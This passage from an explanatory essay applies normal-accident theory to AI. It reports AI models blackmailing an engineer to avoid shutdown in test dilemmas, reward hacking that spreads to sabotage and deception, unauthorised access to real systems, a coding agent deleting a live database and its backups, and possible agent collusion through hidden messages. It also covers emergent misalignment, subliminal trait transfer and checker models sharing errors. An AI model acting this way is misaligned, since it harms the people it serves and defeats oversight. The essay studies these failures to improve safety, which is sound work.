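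The 0.001 does not prove that the model's design is safe. Like most of this research, the study used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In 48 of that model's 64 layers, the add-on did not reach the part that combines information from different words. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may therefore have had less effect on this model. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't tell how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

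Misalignment is also hard to measure. Most studies use a short list of questions from the original experiment. Domingues and colleagues found that eight models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight-question version, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the researchers' own scale. The short test can also give a positive result after training that looks harmless. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned in models fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. An earlier study had reported 4.0% for deliberately misaligned code. Either harmless data can also cause misalignment or the test picks up something else, and in both cases a rate of a few per cent is hard to interpret.

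### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They worked in three steps:

1. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, each a pattern that tends to appear with some kind of text.
2. They compared the features before and after the bad fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
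3. They strengthened or weakened these features one at a time and recorded how the answers changed.

Ten features had a strong effect. The most powerful, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", is normally active in text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

This suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice can lead a model to imitate a villain. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and argument can imitate many characters, including villains. Fine-tuning it on bad advice about cars strengthens whatever makes that advice more likely, including imitation of a villain, so the model also behaves like a villain in other ways.

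Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated those features, and found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other features seem to protect a model. Strengthening them reduces misalignment, although weakening them does little to cause it.

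The persona explanation has the best support so far, though researchers still disagree. Domingues and colleagues list rival explanations that emphasise the intention implied by the data, or the training process itself. Each explanation is based on different models and data, so nobody has tested them against one another.

Even an incomplete explanation can help researchers detect and correct misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their ordinary tests detected misalignment only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Only about 120 examples of secure code were needed to bring the model trained on insecure code almost back to normal. Investigators could likewise correct the fault in the Comet airliners' square windows once they had found it. But Wang and colleagues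 point out that they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for. Finding a feature that matters for some unknown misbehaviour would be much harder.

### Cheating that spreads

The models in these experiments learned from deliberately bad examples. Reward hacking could produce the same effect without anyone intending it. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as a natural result of training against an imperfect measure.

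In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed cheating. The models learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage safety research and to pretend to be better behaved than they were. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment independently with a model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and hints about two ways to cheat, one of which was to exit the program before any test ran. Most misconduct increased as the model cheated more. In one scenario, the model could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Misconduct did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

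MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that if the instructions during training describe cheating as acceptable in this case, the model still cheats but the misconduct doesn't spread. This remedy also worked for Jose and Stastny. It fits the persona account, because someone who cheats with permission isn't necessarily a bad person. But the remedy isn't dependable. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which it had no measurable benefit.

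Jose and Stastny then tried to protect a model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model adopted this view on every test of its opinions and defended reward hacking even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

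As in Perrow's examples, the protection made things worse. This case is more worrying because a developer who had checked the protection beforehand would have concluded that it worked. The documents steered a model as intended when they were used to teach it a new association, between reward hacking and certain ethical views, but failed when they were used to overcome an association the model already had.

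How far cheating spreads to other behaviour also depends on the set-up. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but none of the broad misalignment that training on bad advice had caused.

### Can anyone forecast misalignment before training?

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would clearly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. The forecaster could read the data but had to answer without training the model.

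Each forecaster's score measures how often it gave a higher risk to a case in which the misbehaviour increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

A purpose-built system did much better, scoring 0.80. Its language model reads the dataset and rates how consistently and broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple formula combines those ratings with how common each kind of misbehaviour was in earlier training runs and how often the target model already misbehaves. Chen and colleagues tested the system on stronger models than those it had learned from, which is how a developer would need to use it.

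This shows that emergent misalignment is at least partly predictable, so it is not unforeseeable in the strongest sense. The forecasts are still too rough to rely on. The system was right about 70% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of increases and non-increases. In the original test set, misbehaviour increased in about 22% of cases. If the system is equally good at recognising both outcomes, then out of 1,000 such cases:

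- **Misbehaviour increases in 220:** the system gives a warning for 154 and misses 66.
- **Misbehaviour does not increase in 780:** the system gives a false warning for 234.

Three in five warnings would be false, and the developer would still miss almost a third of the problems. Chen and colleagues also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove risky examples from ordinary training data, the models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

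A more basic limit is that somebody has to name the misbehaviour first. The system gives a probability for each of 16 listed kinds, and like a fault tree it leaves out any that its designers did not think of. Chen and colleagues suggest predicting instead whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour at all. The rating for how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour tracked how many of the 16 kinds appeared, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a kind outside the list.

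Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity in response to a question, before any harmful fine-tuning, could also help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This method needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually don't have.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could pick up a teacher's traits from text that had no visible connection with them. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The experiment went like this:

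1. The researchers instruct a teacher to love owls, for example.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student, which starts from the same original model, on the numbers.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it names owls more often than before.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that they had told to love Donald Trump, a small model called Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers. A student trained on ordinary numbers did so in 0.06%. Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed this. In one check, a simple statistical classifier could barely tell numbers with a hidden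 preference from ordinary ones.

The results were also hard to predict. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. For elephants, dogs and tigers, training Qwen on numbers generated by a model that favoured the animal made Qwen less likely to name it. The researchers expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect by leaving less room for a hidden signal, but the effect grew stronger.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. When they used LoRA, it was strongest at a medium add-on size, though the exact size varied by animal. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. Before training, one student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the instructions were the same as in training and in 12.9% when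 the researchers left them out.

The effect may matter more than the word "artefact" suggests, since many developers use LoRA because it is cheap. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service trains models. The effect's fragility could also cause safety testers to miss it. A tester who left out the usual instructions would have found a student with almost no special interest in wolves, and might have approved it.

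Other researchers have found more ways for traits to pass between models. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and two of five preferences passed strongly to the student. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a student that trained only on its own answers, which were scored by a model with a hidden trait. The student acquired the trait through the scores. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that once the first student had acquired a trait, it faded only slowly over a series of models, each trained on the last.

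Nobody designed these routes, and ordinary checks did not cover them, as with the route by which oil reached the engine room of the Dauntless Colocotronis. A developer could try to block them by never training a model on data from a closely related model. Attempts to pass traits between unrelated models using numbers have mostly failed. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions a study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different designs, so this precaution may also fail.

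*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits are passed on together in a regular way, which offers some hope of predicting the effect. It tested only open models in which teacher and student started out identical. In all this work the researchers planted the traits, most of which were harmless preferences, so they found the effect before it had caused any known damage. An accidental case would be difficult to notice.

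### Can developers steer what a model learns?

In tests around the release of its Claude 4 models, Anthropic found that the models sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this mostly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model could send emails and use other tools.

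They then compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the test dilemmas:

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its values | about 3% |
| A much larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the model advises a person who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

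The last remedy used only 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 85 million for the one above it, and its examples looked much less like the test. Its success is therefore better evidence that the model had learned something general. This model also did better than those trained on dilemmas in a separate, broader audit. Training on cases close to the test lowered the test score without making the model much better elsewhere. This is dangerous because it hides the problem.

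Developers can steer a model's behaviour well beyond the examples they train it on, and can partly explain why, but they cannot yet reliably predict which training will have this effect. Kutasov and colleagues repeatedly call their results surprising, and they found their best method by trying many. They do not think this method would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged that.

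Machines can now do some of this searching. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents proposed and tested remedies for ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best methods also worked on larger models and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is strong evidence that developers can reduce a fault once they have a good test for it, but people already understood these faults well.

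Anthropic still wants better ways to foresee the effects of training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason the company increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models. Other reasons are to understand misaligned behaviour and to catch it as it happens. This fits the experience of Kutasov and colleagues, who found out which training worked by trying it and testing the results.

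Outside the laboratory, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, which is partly why Lindsey's team has moved towards more immediate safety work. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning are less likely to spot trouble.

Some of these incidents happened during safety tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking to measure their abilities, and a mistake in another firm's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In a fourth incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

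Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: a habit of reasoning towards convenient conclusions and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in documents published with earlier models. In this case, researchers had found the behaviour before it affected anyone outside the company, but it still reached real systems.

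## What happens when AI agents interact with one another and with other software?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it with software tools, for example by editing files, running code or sending messages. Companies often combine several agents, so that one plans a job, another does it and a third checks the result.

A group of interacting AI agents looks complex by Perrow's criteria. The agents share models, tools and data, get much of their information from one another's messages, and run on neural networks that nobody fully understands. An agent may also act on any text it reads, including an email or a web page. How tightly coupled the group is depends more on its design. An agent can do a lot of damage in seconds, but software, unlike a chemical reaction, can usually be programmed to wait for hours without harm.

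### The flash crash of 2010

Programs much simpler than AI agents have already caused trouble by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% in minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to the regulators' report quoted by TraderPlanet. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion. Its target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

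That rule works if high volume means many buyers. But as buyers became scarce, high-frequency traders' computers began buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato (FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). This raised the volume without adding buyers who would keep the contracts. If this reselling doubled the volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the program would try to sell 18,000 in the next minute instead of 9,000. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

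No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Chilton (2010), one of the regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Prices began to recover after the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Even a very short delay can loosen the coupling between programs that react in milliseconds.

### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways a group of AI agents can do harm. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate when people do not want them to, for instance by keeping prices high.

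They also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely, which *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises. Two of them resemble Perrow's ideas: network effects, in which a small change spreads through connected systems, and destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops. The others are unequal information, selection pressures, commitment problems, security weaknesses, and "emergent agency", meaning goals or abilities that only the group has. *The AI risk repository* (2024) warns that agents that are safe individually may be dangerous together, much as Leveson argues about the parts of any system.

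*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adds a study of observed failures to this taxonomy of possible ones. It examines 1,642 records of agents at work in seven popular systems, which failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. It sorts the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as breakdowns in communication; and inadequate checking of results.

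Most of these are ordinary design faults rather than hidden interactions. Changes to the systems improved results by up to 15.6%, and models have become much more capable since 2025, so the failure rates are out of date. But *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an engineer cannot tell from the design alone which of the 14 types of failure a new system is most likely to show. It also cites research in which a single agent with the same tools often did as well as a group, at much lower cost. For some tasks it may be safest to use a single agent, the kind of simplification Perrow recommends.

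Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an idea of how hard a complete list would be to compile. Its researchers sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types, then checked how many types they would have found in a smaller sample:

| Failed runs examined | Average share of the 26 types found |
|---|---|
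| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

All the broader categories appeared within 50 runs, so an engineer can learn the general pattern from a small sample. The 26 types are only those found in the full set of runs, and there may be others. A type that accounts for one failure in 3,000 has about a one in three chance of being absent from all 3,211 runs. Rare types can also be harmful. Those that took longest to appear included agents misreading the output of their tools.

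### What happens after one message goes wrong

Fault injection can show how far a single error spreads. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, such as fixing software and administering websites. In many of the runs they lost, delayed or altered one message. They compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | How the worker's evidence reaches the final decision | Success after a fault |
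|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Through a verifier | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | Through a supervisor, who also decides | 3.2% |
| Flat | Through a verifier, with a second copy going straight to the agent that decides | 53.0% |

Across all arrangements, 80.2% of the faults ended in failure. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because a run could fail for lacking the required evidence even if its answer was right. Still, sequential and hierarchical groups failed on about 97% of the faulty runs whose fault-free counterparts succeeded, so the faults caused most of the failures.

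The flat arrangement's advantage came almost entirely from the second copy of the evidence. When the worker's evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, the flat group's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the others. When the fault occurred before the two routes separated, the difference was less than one percentage point. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27%. None of the three models was among the strongest available, but a stronger model would also be unable to use evidence it didn't receive.

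About a fifth of the failures were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign of trouble. Lost evidence was always noticeable, but when part of a message was missing and the rest was readable, 76% of the failures were silent. The second copy barely reduced silent failures, which made up more than half of the remaining failures in the flat arrangement. Perrow described operators who do not know that anything is wrong, and the programs here were in a similar position.

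Protection worked well when it matched the fault. Zhou and colleagues made agents resend lost requests, ignore duplicates, and fetch the evidence again if it looked incomplete. Together, these measures raised the success rate to 100% for all five faults in the main test. They failed in all 18 runs of a further test of common-cause failure, in which the same corruption affected every route, including the newly fetched copy of the evidence.

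In the website administration tasks, an agent that missed one observation could sometimes recover without any special protection by looking at the site again. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with one of the models, 82 received a later table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that received no later table failed. Perrow lists feedback loops among the marks of complexity, but this loop provided slack by giving agents another chance to get the data they had missed.

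More connections can also spread mistakes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines when a network of agents can be reliable in normal work and still keep errors from spreading. In a hypothetical network, an agent that receives a mistaken message might accept it 20% of the time. If each mistaken agent messages three others, it misleads 0.6 of them on average, and an error that starts with one agent reaches about 2.5 agents before it dies out. If each messages six others, it misleads 1.2 on average, and the error can keep spreading until it runs out of new agents.

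According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), safety tests of single agents cannot predict cascading failures and collusion, though this may be too pessimistic about cascades. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent in a group changed an error that passed through it, then combined these measurements along the path of the messages. They tested this method on six arrangements, including voting and debate. The predicted ranking of the most vulnerable set-ups had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a more direct statistical method.

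So engineers can predict a good deal about a group of agents from its members, though Yu and colleagues measured the agents within the group rather than separately. They also chose which kinds of error to inject, so their result covers how known errors spread but not how new ones appear. When they gave reference documents to the agent their method had identified as the weak point, accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than in groups without such documents. Part of that gain may have come from the documents themselves rather than from choosing the right agent.

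### When the checker makes the same mistake

Using one model to check another is a form of redundancy, and it protects people only if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models and three wrong answers per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

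Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but buying from different companies does not reliably prevent this. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after controlling for which company made the models and how they were designed. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two good models that agreed on the right answer would both be marked wrong. If the rest of the effect is real, a second model becomes less useful as a check as models improve, even though each model is more reliable.

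Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, each with four options, and gets 1,000 wrong. A second model, which is also right 90% of the time, answers the same questions, and a person looks into every disagreement. An error gets through only if both models choose the same wrong answer:

| Assumption about the second model | Also wrong on | Same wrong answer, so the error gets through |
|---|---|---|
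| Its mistakes are independent | 100 of the 1,000 | 33 |
| It is wrong just as often, but agrees 60% of the time when both are wrong | 100 | 60 |
| It also finds the same questions hard, and is wrong on half of them | 500 | 300 |

The figure of one half in the last row is an assumption, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If the figure is right, the check catches 70% of errors instead of the 97% the designer expected, and nine times as many get through. If the models' errors were independent, adding a third model would reduce the 33 missed errors to about one. If the third model instead repeats 80% of the mistakes that the first two share, 240 of the 300 missed errors remain. The third pump in the earlier cooling system had the same problem, because it relied on the shared power supply.

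A model that grades others has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. A company that used such a grader to decide whether a weaker model was safe to release would tend to be too optimistic.

Voting among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had each been right 80% of the time and made errors independently, a majority vote would have been right on more than 99% of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 random guesses at a question with four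 options would include the right answer about as often.

A better check uses different information. For example, a program can run the code a model has written, and an agent can look up the law instead of relying on another model's memory. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that when evidence was corrupted, another copy of it did not help, but checking the source again did.

### Agents and ordinary software

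In April 2026 a coding agent was working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. It deleted the company's main database and all the backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Several things had to combine:

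- The agent guessed that a command would affect only a test version of the system.
- It found a long-lived access key on the disk, with permissions broad enough to reach the live system.
- Railway, the company that hosted the database, delayed deletions for 48 hours if a customer used its website, but carried them out at once if a program sent the command.
- The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command erased both.

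Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that automated scripts had always relied on commands taking effect immediately. That is reasonable for a script, which does only what somebody has written and probably tested. The agent chose its own actions, as a person would, but it used the route meant for scripts, where its commands took effect immediately.

PocketOS's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. He had a point, since a tired employee with the same key could have done the same damage. The combination of failures resembles a system accident, but the individual failures were familiar. Storing backups beside the original is a well-known mistake, and Railway had already guarded against accidental deletion on its website with a 48-hour delay. Railway later recovered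 the data and extended the delay to commands from programs. This protects customers from mistaken deletions whatever the cause, but not from an agent that alters data instead of deleting it.

Agents might also overload other software without making any mistake. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, was disrupted for 7 hours and 47 minutes on 17 August 2026. Tsai (2026), in *GitHub Outage*, quotes GitHub as saying it had failed to add capacity fast enough. The number of changes users saved each month had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. GitHub does not attribute this growth to agents in the passage Tsai quotes, although coding agents are an obvious possible cause.

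The overload spread through a more typical hidden interaction. GitHub's systems add capacity automatically when a service gets busy. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) describes how the rule for one service monitored the service but not a helper program that ran beside it. The helper reached its limit, and the overload spread to the machines that distribute traffic and then to the system that checks users' identities.

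In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein predicts a worse kind of incident. Companies will let agents repair failing systems, and this will usually work. But one day the agents will misunderstand a failure and make it worse. The engineers who take over will have to work out both the original fault and what the agents did, and they may have to stop agents that keep trying to repair the system. Agents have already left test environments and broken into other systems, which Hochstein takes as evidence that they can act in ways nobody expects. His scenario is a forecast, but operators at Three Mile Island and in Spain also made things worse with actions that seemed sensible.

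### Agents that find faults

Agents can also help people understand a failure sooner. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning at Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, when answers to customers were stopping halfway. Within 14 minutes an agent had ruled out several explanations, narrowed the cause to a software bug or a shortage of capacity, and recommended what to do next to an engineer, who made the decision.

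This is one success, which the company chose to publish about its own product. The division of work is still a good answer to Hochstein's worry, because 96.9% of the agent's actions only read information, which rarely makes a failure worse. But the agent's diagnosis can be wrong. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes models as superhuman at reading logs but still prone to confuse correlation with causation. An engineer who accepts a confident but mistaken explanation may lose more time than the agent saved.

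Logs give agents and engineers an advantage that operators of physical plants lack. A company can keep every message between its agents. Engineers can then repeat a run with one message changed, as Zhou and colleagues did, to see what difference it makes. Logs also let them find near misses that would otherwise leave no trace. In one set of faulty runs, every flat group completed its task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

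A complete log is useful only if somebody can tell which messages matter, and the most dangerous ones may look normal. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents could collude through messages hidden in innocent text. Traits can also pass between models in unrelated text, as when a student model picked up a preference for owls from another model's lists of numbers, and reading the log would probably not reveal this either.

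## Do the argument and the replies to it carry over to AI?

Perrow developed his theory for machines whose designers knew what each part was for. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) argued that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He thought that AI systems were opaque and fast, that their safeguards added parts that could interact, and that the people running them had goals besides safety.

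How far this is true depends on the use. An AI system may sort holiday photographs or defend a warship, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular system has to explain which interactions matter there. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, suggest a method. The analyst lists the things the AI can affect, rates the coupling and the interactions around each one, and reads the risk of a system accident from a table:

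| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The analyst also estimates the worst possible damage by imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the AI. Williams and Yampolskiy tried this on a robot vacuum cleaner. They rated the risk of a system accident as medium and the worst damage as a few hundred dollars, for example if somebody drove it down the stairs. Then a similar robot got tangled in the hair of a person sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. Williams and Yampolskiy admit in a footnote that this was more harm than they had thought possible, even though they had been looking for the worst case in a simple household machine.

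The ratings also depend on who makes them. Williams and Yampolskiy concede that a process can look complex to a beginner and linear to an experienced operator, so the critics' charge that Perrow's chart is circular applies to the table too. Examining Perrow's premises one at a time is more useful.

### Are the interactions hidden?

Machines that adjust themselves surprised engineers long before neural networks were common. In the 1970s and 1980s, some factories and plants began to use adaptive controllers, which estimate how a process behaves and change their own settings to suit it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault called bursting:

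1. The controller works well for a long time, and the process hardly varies.
2. The steady signal contains too little information for the controller to estimate its settings correctly, so they drift.
3. The settings become so wrong that the process starts to swing back and forth.
4. The swings provide the missing information. The controller corrects itself, and the process becomes steady again.

An operator who had never heard of bursting would see a plant go wrong and then recover, with nothing broken. The fault appeared only when the controller was running a real plant, so its designers had no way of predicting it, according to Williams and Yampolskiy. Engineers later found ways to make it less common.

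Trained networks are harder to analyse than these controllers, partly because their parts have no specification. Developers may treat the whole model as one component, which seems to remove the interactions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) objects that this only groups a vast number of parts, inputs and human choices into one unit.

The inputs are also open-ended. Combinatorial testing needs a list of inputs, but a chatbot accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words. Testers can group similar requests, but requests in the same group may still differ in ways that matter. Williams and Yampolskiy cite research in which changing one pixel made a network misclassify an image, although any tester would have put the two versions in the same group.

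Knowledge of a model also goes out of date quickly. Airliners changed slowly enough for old lessons to stay useful, but AI companies release new models every few months, and a lesson about one model may not apply to the next.

Developers can, however, examine a model far more closely than anyone can examine a reactor in use. They can read every number inside the model, change one and run the model again on the same input. Researchers found the "toxic persona" feature behind some emergent misalignment this way. Kroll and colleagues also point out that operating systems and databases have long surprised the people who built them. But a programmer investigating a database can read code that somebody wrote for a purpose, unlike the numbers in a model.

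Maas raises the further problem that nobody may know what a near miss looks like in an AI system. When a reactor comes close to an accident, the instruments usually record something odd. If a model nearly gives a dangerous answer, though, the only record may be an ordinary answer. Developers can partly solve this by asking the same question many times, because most language models generate answers with some randomness. If 3 answers in 1,000 are dangerous, the other 997 can be counted as near misses.

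Before a failure, therefore, the premise that interactions are hidden holds more strongly for AI than for most machines. After a failure, people investigating an AI system often have better evidence than plane crash investigators do, if they know which behaviour to look for.

### What copying changes

No two aircraft are quite the same, as Boeing's engineers learned from the badly bonded fuselage of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, but copies of an AI model are identical. A developer can run a million tests on as many copies as it can afford, and what it learns applies to all of them.

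Suppose a million tests produce no dangerous answer. By the rule given earlier, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, as long as the tests resemble real use. A million trials would be an extraordinary number for a reactor. But if customers send the model a billion requests a day, a failure rate just below 3 in a million would still mean nearly 3,000 dangerous answers a day.

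Copies also gather experience quickly. A million copies of a model would accumulate a billion hours of operation in about six weeks, while the world's nuclear reactors would need centuries. The kind of learning that made airliners safe could in principle happen much faster with AI, but people would have to notice and report the failures, and the company would have to keep the model, or at least its main features, long enough to benefit.

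Identical copies of an AI system share every fault. If an unusual request makes one copy misbehave, it will probably do the same to the others, so a second copy gives little protection as a backup. This is an almost pure case of common-cause failure. Maas recommends using AI systems with different designs so that one fault does not affect them all. That should help, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several suppliers gives less protection than it would if their models failed independently.

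Developers can repair or withdraw a model more easily than an airline can replace its fleet. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch every customer to an older version, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

### Is there slack?

Maas argues that AI systems are tightly coupled because they act faster than people can follow. He gives share trading, computer networks and the battlefield as examples, and warns of a "flash war", in which competing military systems escalate a conflict the way trading programs once drove down share prices.

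He also describes uses of AI with plenty of slack, such as the software some courts have used to help decide prison sentences. Biased software can do serious harm, but people have to act on its advice, and that takes time. Somebody can check the results for suspicious patterns before the damage spreads.

According to Williams and Yampolskiy, people can intervene only if they have enough time, can see the state of the system, pay enough attention to it, and know how to correct the fault. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another, so a week to intervene is useless if nobody looks at the system.

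Attention is often the weakest of the four. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that American investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for having no adequate way to deal with the complacency that automation produces. People stop watching a machine closely when it nearly always works, and this is likely to get worse as AI systems become more reliable.

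The owners of an AI system can largely choose how tightly coupled it is, because software can usually be delayed. The company that hosted PocketOS's database added slack by extending its 48-hour delay on deletions to commands from programs. Competition discourages such delays, because a trader or an army that pauses for a person to check each decision may lose to one that does not. Perrow's premise about coupling is therefore true of AI where speed brings an advantage, but tight coupling is mostly avoidable elsewhere.

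### Do safeguards add complexity?

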